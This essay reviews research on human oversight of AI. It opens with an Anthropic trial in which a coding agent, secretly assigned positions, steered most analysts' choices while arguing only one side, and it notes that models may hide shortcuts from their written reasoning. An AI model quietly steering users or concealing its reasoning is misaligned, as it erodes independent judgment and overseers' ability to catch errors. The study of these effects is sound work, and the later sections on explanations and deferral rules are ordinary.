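Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, so researchers cannot count how often a person accepts right advice and resists wrong advice, but a person can still let a model make these decisions for her. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that the company published in October 2026.

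Researchers asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The analysts worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

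On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out along with the final one:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership;
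- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

*现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 新智元, points out that each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points. The choices could therefore determine whether the service met the board's standard.

The analysts didn't know that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

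On the four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The 50 analysts made 200 analytical decisions. In 77% of them, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Analysts were 53 percentage points less likely to switch when the agent agreed with them. The 60% figure is probably based on only about two dozen decisions, because analysts had a position before the agent gave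 its view in at most about 46 decisions, and the coin flip that determined the agent's position would have made it disagree in about half of those.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These results don't prove that the experts hadn't noticed the agent's influence, although some press coverage treated them as proof. People who defend a statistical method seldom mention who first suggested it, and an analyst may repeat an argument because she has considered it and finds it convincing. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along, and they note that participants remembered most of their decisions accurately.

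Even so, the answers show that a well-argued written justification is poor evidence of independent judgment. IT之家 reports that trust in AI, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably predict who would be less influenced.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if a coin flip had assigned the agent to favour it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent also influenced the recommendation through the four earlier analytical decisions, so it could affect the answer of an analyst who made up her own mind about the last question. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions on those four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing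 the more common recommendation.

Both options were defensible, so the trial measures the agent's influence on the analysts, not their errors. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a sensible suggestion to save time. But according to Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent failed to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and its influence came from "making the case for only one option." A reviewer who checked the finished analysis for errors would have found nothing wrong with the analysts' choices.

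The influence may be weaker in other settings. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the hidden instructions made the agent take a side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had spent years studying farms might have had firmer opinions about how to measure productivity. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect of 72 points is too large for that to matter much.

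The agent may well have made the work better in other respects. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses by people who used it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those by people who didn't. It also gives a median time of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But people weren't randomly assigned to use the agent. Eleven of the 61 participants chose to work without it, and they may have differed from the rest in skill or in how seriously they took the task. The group was also so small that the 55% represents only six people.

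An agent without assigned preferences wouldn't be neutral. When the researchers ran it with no hidden position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who use the same agent may therefore reach the same conclusion because they share its preferences. If two analysts use agents that favour the same options, and each independently follows the agent 86% of the time, they will make the same choice on a given question about 76% of the time and on all four questions about one time in three. If they chose at random, they would agree on all four only one time in 16. A board that receives two matching reports might think the second confirms the first, when both may reflect the same agent preferences.

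## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Researchers, regulators and software vendors have long hoped that overseers who see a model's reasons will be better at noticing its mistakes. The analysts in Anthropic's trial heard plenty of reasons from their agent and often ended up repeating them, but the hope isn't foolish. It rests on four assumptions:

- The explanation reflects why the model made its prediction.
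- The overseer reads the explanation and can judge whether it is sound.
- Wrong predictions tend to come with unsound explanations.
- An overseer who notices an unsound explanation acts on it.

All four assumptions hold for the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. If it labels a husky as a wolf, and software highlights the part of the photo the classifier relied on, anyone can see that this part is snow, ignore the label and look at the animal. In lending and medicine, each assumption can fail.

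### Five kinds of explanation

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants approved or rejected loan requests using different kinds of explanation. One group saw feature weights, which show how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the prediction. These were Shapley values, which divide the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant among those facts.

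Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 20%. A low income alone would raise it to 26%, a gap in employment alone to 24%, and both together to 40%. Income adds 6 points if we count it first and 16 if we count it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The gap's value, calculated the same way, is 9, and 20 + 11 + 9 = 40. With more facts, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Shapley values describe the model's arithmetic, but they don't show whether people with a gap in employment really default more often.

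Another group saw the three past applicants most like the current one. For images, software can highlight regions, for instance with a heat map over a photo of a mole. A readable model, such as a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. A language model can write a rationale in prose, such as "This mole is suspicious because its border is irregular."

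### Reasons that are not the model's reasons

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. Some explanations can't be faithful. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), one model classified photos of moles, and a different model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the classifications. Even if those reasons were sensible, they couldn't show how the classifier had reached its predictions.

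Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that even when one language model produces both the recommendation and the rationale, the rationale is not a report on the model's inner workings, because both come from the same process of generating plausible text. If developers penalise a model for shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

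The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an after-the-fact explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the overseer doesn't know which these are. Rudin also argued that readable models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. One of her example models predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if he is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if he has more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use and that draws on far more information.

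*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation's faithfulness to the model is "largely irrelevant" when a person has to decide a single case, and that the explanation should be judged by whether it helps them work out if the answer is right. The paper cites studies in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with after-the-fact explanations.

Readable models can even make decisions worse. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a multinational fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations and performed better with an opaque model than with a readable one that was about as good. Interviews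 suggested that employees who could follow the model rejected its recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the processes behind them. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

This is a good reply to the claim that readable models help frontline decision-makers, but Rudin's case for them is broader. When the model is a three-line rule, a defendant's lawyer can find a mistyped number of prior offences and show that it changed the result. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model or judge whether it will work on new kinds of case. Readable models therefore seem most valuable to auditors and developers, who can correct a bad rule before it affects thousands of people.

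### Reading and judging an explanation

Many people barely read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 87% of the participants who were shown an attention test hidden in an explanation failed it. The paper acknowledges that the test was too well hidden, but the result still suggests that most participants didn't read every explanation in detail. The model's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, though a glance at its suggestion may have been enough for that gain.

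Experts can also disagree about which explanations are good. In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists scored explanations for correctness and for how much they would support a diagnosis, with only fair to moderate agreement. Lay people had more trouble judging the explanations. When the classifier was right, they trusted written rationales more than heat maps or examples of similar cases, especially among explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor.

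A sound reason can also accompany a wrong answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma, and the rationale was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Atypical moles are often asymmetrical, so someone checking the photo could easily confirm this reason. The study's rationales rarely included made-up clinical signs but frequently included ambiguous ones.

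### More agreement, right or wrong

In early experiments, explanations seemed to improve decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these improvements had appeared only when the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy. They therefore used a model about as accurate as their participants. People working with the model did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

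Later experiments have found similar results. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the model was wrong.

Xu and colleagues' first experiment shows that a good average can hide this effect. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photos each. The classifier was always right about ten of the photos and wrong about two. Without its predictions, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw the predictions.

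| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales gave the best overall results, but only because the model was usually right. Compared with showing confidence alone, adding a rationale raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, rationales would raise overall accuracy with any model that was right more than about 58% of the time. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would therefore conclude that rationales had improved oversight, even though they had made people worse at catching the model's errors. Even with rationales, people were right about 77% of the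 time, compared with 83% for the model.

Physicians reacted differently. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary-care doctors to name skin conditions from photos, a much harder task. Without the model, the doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 with a written rationale, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the doctors' accuracy without the model was already too low to fall much. Better evidence for expertise comes from medical students, who worked on the same task and relied on the model more than the doctors did.

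### A contest for health innovations

Lane and colleagues ran an experiment on the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged whether 48 real entries were good enough to go on to the next round. Some decided without help, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

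Lane and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports on 3,002 decisions. Evaluators who received a recommendation, with or without a rationale, outperformed those who received neither. Adding the rationale didn't improve the quality of their decisions, but it did make them more compliant. According to the earlier paper, people followed recommendations to reject an entry on subjective grounds 12 percentage points more often when a rationale was included. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective and people could check them against the entry.

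A 2026 version of the research is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved decisions only when shown without a rationale, and that rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, and 54% of the time in the group that didn't. Since overall agreement was similar with and without a rationale, rationales seem to have done harm by changing which recommendations people followed. However, correctness was judged by the opinion of four experts, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

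### Choosing not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested how people respond when an explanation reveals that a model is biased. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by a model as low risk and the other as high risk. Those who learned that the model penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. This shows that explanations can change people's decisions, but the overrides didn't necessarily correct wrong predictions, since a model can predict repayment well and still treat people unfairly.

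About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants who earned a bonus when loans were repaid were especially likely to view the prediction and avoid the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This gap almost vanished when the researcher, Chan, replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so the participants weren't simply avoiding extra reading. A lender that rewards its staff for repaid loans therefore gives them a reason to avoid explanations.

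In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness. A model had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment, and participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably too harsh if it was based on the gap, but the certificate gave no reason to doubt it otherwise. Instead, the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

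Like someone who knows about Professor Glotz's broken leg, the loan officer has a fact that the model lacks. A faithful explanation would show her whether that fact undermines the prediction. This is probably the best use for feature weights, and Chan's result suggests that people need help to see it. However, in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants assessed candidates alone and then again with a model's recommendation, and seeing the model's reasoning made them trust it more and draw less on what only they knew.

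### Mazes and moles

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation helps people decide better than both the model and an unaided person only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer.

Suppose a model predicts whether a maze has a path through it. If it outputs "yes" with no explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter whether the drawing reflects how the model reached its answer, because she can check the path itself. She can catch errors even if she is much worse at mazes than the model.

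Even here, people can't always use the explanation to tell whether the answer is right. A path that crosses a wall is a bad explanation, but the answer could still be right because another path might exist. And if the model answers "no", it has no path for people to check.

For explanations to help, checking the model's answer must also be easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which checking the model's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the exercise. Participants tended to accept the model's decision without examining the explanation closely.

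Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation made verification possible, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did so when they saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the distinction isn't always obvious. For example, they counted a written rationale as verifiable for trivia questions but not for multiple-choice questions about a long document.

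Doctors can't verify most diagnoses by following an explanation step by step. A doctor can confirm that a mole has the irregular border cited in an explanation, but some harmless moles have irregular borders too, so she would need a biopsy to be sure of the diagnosis. Predictions about the future are even harder to verify. Nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will be arrested next year, even if they know how much weight the model gave each factor.

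Software can make some medical findings easier to check by marking where they are. If it marks a suspected bleed on a scan, a radiologist can look at the exact spot. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes a study in which internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly more accurately with such annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly. But the annotations can't help anyone verify that the rest of the image is clear.

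Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, provide the most encouraging evidence for written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one image. Those given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

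The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning adopted it 30.4% of the time. Without the reasoning, they adopted it 30.6% of the time if the accompanying comments were also wrong and 25.0% if the comments were right. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right and 94.0% if it was wrong. They don't seem to have used the quality of the reasoning to decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

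Part of the advantage came from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 16 of the 20 cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (15). The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. That comparison is inconclusive because it leaves out many cases where the format could have mattered. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

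The list of five diagnoses did more obvious harm. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63.3% of cases if the explanation was right and in 80.0% if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

### Showing doubt instead of reasons

An overseer who can't verify an answer may still want to know how likely it is to be wrong. Uncertainty displays show this directly, for example as a probability or a range, without requiring her to judge an argument.

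Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and it labels 80 of its predictions 95% likely to be right and the other 20 only 70% likely. If the model is calibrated, six of its ten errors are among the 20 doubtful cases. An overseer with time to examine only 20 cases would encounter six errors if she chose those, but only two, on average, if she chose at random. The labels don't show which six predictions are wrong, so she still needs to know enough about each case to judge the prediction.

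In some studies, showing people a model's confidence helped them at least as much as explaining its prediction. Fok and Weld note that highlighting the words behind a model's judgment of a text helped people no more than showing its confidence. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study gained at least as much from a prediction with its confidence as from one with a written rationale. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which high model confidence was associated with correct decisions, whereas good-quality rationales helped readers accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on incorrect suggestions.

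Displayed confidence scores can also mislead people. If predictions shown with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the scores draw attention away from cases that need it. People may also respond to confidence in unhelpful ways. Loconte and colleagues found that participants resisted a lie detector's highest-confidence judgments that someone was lying.

Another way to show doubt is to present reasons on both sides. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the MIT Solve experiment propose testing systems that give arguments for both accepting and rejecting an entry. Such systems would at least avoid arguing for only one side, as the agent in Anthropic's trial did. But they might make a clear-cut decision look close, because a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything.

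None of these displays helps much with confident errors. In the example, four of the ten errors are among the 80 predictions that the model labels 95% likely to be right, and the overseer will probably find them only if she has information about those cases that the model lacks.

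## Choosing which cases a person sees

A deferral rule automatically sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the model. An overseer who uses the model's confidence to pick which predictions to examine is doing the same thing by hand. The choice of rule matters because a reviewer can't correct a mistake in a case she never sees.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

The simplest rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. A person reviews a case when the model's chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose any wrong decision costs a benefits agency €500 and a review costs €50. The agency should then review every case in which the model has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the model gives a calibrated probability of fraud, these are the cases between 10% and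 90%. The system clears claimants below that range and flags those above it.

Chow's rule does not account for the reviewer's mistakes. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If she knows some other illness especially well, she should get more of those cases than the model's uncertainty alone would suggest.

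Their alternative, learning to defer, compares the two. Let s be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides it, and let c be the cost of a review. The aim is to choose s for every case, and to train the model, so that this sum over all cases is as small as possible:

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + c)].

Each case adds to the total either the model's loss, if the model decides, or the person's loss plus a penalty c for her time, if she does. If the loss counts errors, the best rule is to give the person a case when her chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c. Madras and colleagues prove that a rule with a fixed penalty for each referral, like Chow's, is the special case in which the person's loss is always the same.

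Nobody knows in advance who will be right about a new case, so the system has to estimate both chances from past cases with known outcomes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made this easier to do well. A training algorithm can't easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show how to improve the model. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag found a substitute that is consistent, which means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the rule that makes the fewest errors. Developers can then train the model and the deferral rule together to suit a particular expert.

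Comparing the model with the reviewer can also protect people from the reviewer's bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients and the model's are less so, the system should send her fewer of that group's cases. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, learning to defer made the whole system more accurate, less biased or both, even when reviewers were inconsistent or biased. But they simulated the reviewers, because data on real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

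### A thousand cases

Suppose either a model or a person could decide each of 1,000 cases. On the 900 easy cases, the model is right 98% of the time and the person 94%. On the 100 hard cases, the model is right 60% of the time and the person 80%.

| Who decides | Easy cases right (of 900) | Hard cases right (of 100) | Total right | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 882 | 60 | 942 | 0 |
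| Person alone | 846 | 80 | 926 | 1,000 |
| Model on easy cases, person on hard ones | 882 | 80 | 962 | 100 |

The person is less accurate than the algorithm overall, but sending her a tenth of the cases lets the system get 20 more answers right. Sending her every case would produce 36 more errors than sending her that tenth, so more human review isn't always safer.

The person adds one right answer for every five reviews, so the reviews are worthwhile if the burden of each is less than a fifth of the harm of an error. Chow's rule would set that limit too high, at two fifths, because it is based only on the model's 40% chance of error on the hard cases and not on the person's. If she were right on only half of the hard cases, the rule would still send them to her, and the total number of right answers would fall to 932, below what the model achieves alone.

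### What can spoil the gain

The example assumes that the system's confidence scores are accurate enough to separate hard cases from easy ones. If the model is overconfident on half of the hard cases, so that it decides those itself and sends 50 easy ones to the person instead, the total falls from 962 to 950 for the same 100 reviews. An organisation can correct much of this by comparing past confidence scores with outcomes and adjusting the scores, but it has to do this again when the cases change. Accurate scores can also help the person who sees them. In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved decision accuracy by 20%.

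Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. Of the 38 errors that remain after the hard cases go to the person, 18 are among the easy cases, which nobody reviews. These errors may be tolerable if they are scattered at random, but if all 18 concern patients with the same rare condition, a deferral rule based on confidence will fail that group every time.

Random checks of the easy cases can reveal such a pattern, but the reviewer's answer shouldn't automatically replace the model's, because in 100 easy cases the model makes two errors on average and the person makes six. A disagreement is a reason to check the case again, perhaps with another reviewer or a further test.

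A reviewer's accuracy may also change once the system starts choosing her cases. Deferral rules usually rely on records of how well people did on an ordinary mix of cases. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. An exploratory analysis suggests that after a long run of identical answers, people began to doubt that the run could continue and switched when they shouldn't have. Uneven caseloads can easily arise by accident, since an imbalance in the training data affected the mix of referred cases under every deferral method the researchers tested. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

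In the example, deferral loses all its benefit if the person's accuracy on hard cases drops from 80% to 60%. Some research, such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), now addresses reviewers whose performance changes over time.

A rule can also refer more cases than people have time to review. If the reviewer can examine only 50 of the 100 hard cases properly, sending her just those gives a total of 952. Sending her all 100 gives 947 if rushing lowers her accuracy to 65%. An overloaded organisation should therefore raise c, the rule's penalty for each review, until the number of referrals matches the time available.

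### Spending a fixed review budget

A new model has no track record, so an organisation doesn't know where its predictions are unreliable. Checking the same number of predictions in every area would spend much of the budget where the model is already good. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a method for learning where the model is weak while spending the budget.

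Their method estimates an average for each of many tasks, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. A model predicts people's answers cheaply, and a limited number of real answers, or labels, serve to correct it. Each task has a difficulty A, which is how much the real answers still vary after making the best use of the model's predictions. If the difficulties were known, the number of labels for each task should be proportional to

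√(w × A / c),

where w is the task's importance and c is the cost of a label. Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 0.16 and 0.04 and their labels cost the same. The square roots are 0.4 and 0.2, so a budget of 300 labels should go 200 to the harder task and 100 to the easier one. The harder task gets twice as many labels, although its difficulty is four times as great, because each extra label on the same task helps less than the last.

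In practice, the difficulty of each task is unknown, so the method estimates it from the labels collected so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for tasks with few labels. It then buys the next label for the task where, according to these raised estimates, it would reduce the overall error most for its cost. The margin stops the method from neglecting a task that happened to look easy in the first few checks.

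In a simulation, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Ye and colleagues found larger benefits in constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty varied more.

A benefits agency could adapt this approach to audit a fraud model, for example by estimating the model's error rate at each local office. That would help the agency find the confident errors that a deferral rule misses. But the method estimates averages, so it could show that one office has a problem without identifying which claimants wrongly lost their benefits.

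### What to tell the reviewer

When the system refers a case to a person, it can show her the model's full probability, a simplified version or nothing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing among these options and deciding which cases to refer. The method uses a function V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see a calibrated probability of x.

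To estimate V, they asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw GPT-4o's probability for 30 statements and could search the web. At a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, whereas the model could be right only half the time. At 81%, participants were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the model. The system should therefore refer a case to a person when V(x) is higher than both x and 1 − x, and decide it automatically otherwise. In this experiment, that meant referring statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%.

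The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how the system calculated it. To test the method's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues had 2,000 new participants work under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What people saw from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Full probability | 74.9% |
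| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among referred cases | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Full probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | Only the share of true statements overall | 68.9% |

The model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. All five results were within two percentage points of the predictions. A record of people's unaided decisions would have been a worse guide, because it implied 61% accuracy on the statements the model rated as likely false, but people who saw the model's low probability were right on 73% of them.

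Choosing who handled each case improved accuracy, but showing people the model's probability for their cases made almost no difference. This is encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer who decides without seeing the prediction can't copy it. *Against human-AI collaboration* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes similar evidence from professionals, in a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The study concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use predictions better, it is best to give each case to either a person or the model, and rarely to a person with the model's help.

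The participants made poor use of confident predictions mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was undecided, though this had little effect on accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the model's confidence to make people listen would seem to raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated numbers at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly lower than with the model's actual numbers.

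Referring statements to these participants helps less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used the same V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, with web access. The share of statements worth referring fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of work would raise this only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These participants are lay people checking facts that the model can look up, so a doctor who can examine the patient may remain useful for longer.

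#### Hiding the exact score

When a person must make every decision, for legal or other reasons, it may help to tell her less about the algorithm's prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist approved or denied 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for each correct decision.

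Specialists who saw only the application were right about 68% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who also saw the model's estimated chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. When they saw only whether the score was above or below 50, they were right 74% of the time and decided about 7% faster. With cut-offs of 30 and 70, they were right 69% and 67% of the time, so simplifying the score helped only when the cut-off was right. The best cut-off is roughly the score at which someone who saw nothing else would change their decision. Here that was 50, because both kinds of error were equally bad for the specialists.

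Removing information helped because specialists gave the score too little weight. A score of 55 seems nearly neutral, so a specialist with a slightly bad impression of the applicant would deny the loan. "Above 50" covers both 55 and 95, so it sounds more convincing.

A simplified score helps by making people follow the model more, which was right for these specialists because the model had access to everything they saw and their own impressions added nothing to its predictions. Following it every time would have given an accuracy of 82%. But someone who has spoken to the applicant needs the difference between 55 and 95 to judge whether her own information should change the decision. This may be why Agarwal and colleagues, whose participants could look things up, found no significant difference between three signals and the full probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong's design is a good way to limit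 the damage from a reviewer who has nothing to add, but it doesn't give her new information.

#### Lists with a guarantee

For questions with many possible answers, such as a diagnosis, the system can show a prediction set, which is a list that contains the true answer in at least a stated share of cases, say 90%. To build one, a developer scores how poorly the true answers in past cases fitted the model's predictions. The developer then finds the cut-off that 90% of those answers meet, and the system lists every answer that meets it for a new patient. The list is longer when the case is less clear. The guarantee holds only on average and only if new patients resemble the past ones, so the lists may miss the true answer far more often for a particular group.

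Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, have the person write a list first. The system may then remove and add answers, subject to two limits:

- If the person's list contains the truth, the system may drop it in at most a share ε of cases.
- If the person's list misses the truth, the system must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

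Suppose a doctor's list contains the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and the hospital sets ε at 5% and δ at 30%. On average, the system may drop the right diagnosis for at most four of the 80 and must add it for at least 14 of the other 20, so the final list contains it for at least 90 patients. The shortest lists that satisfy both limits come from using one cut-off for diagnoses the doctor proposed and another for the rest.

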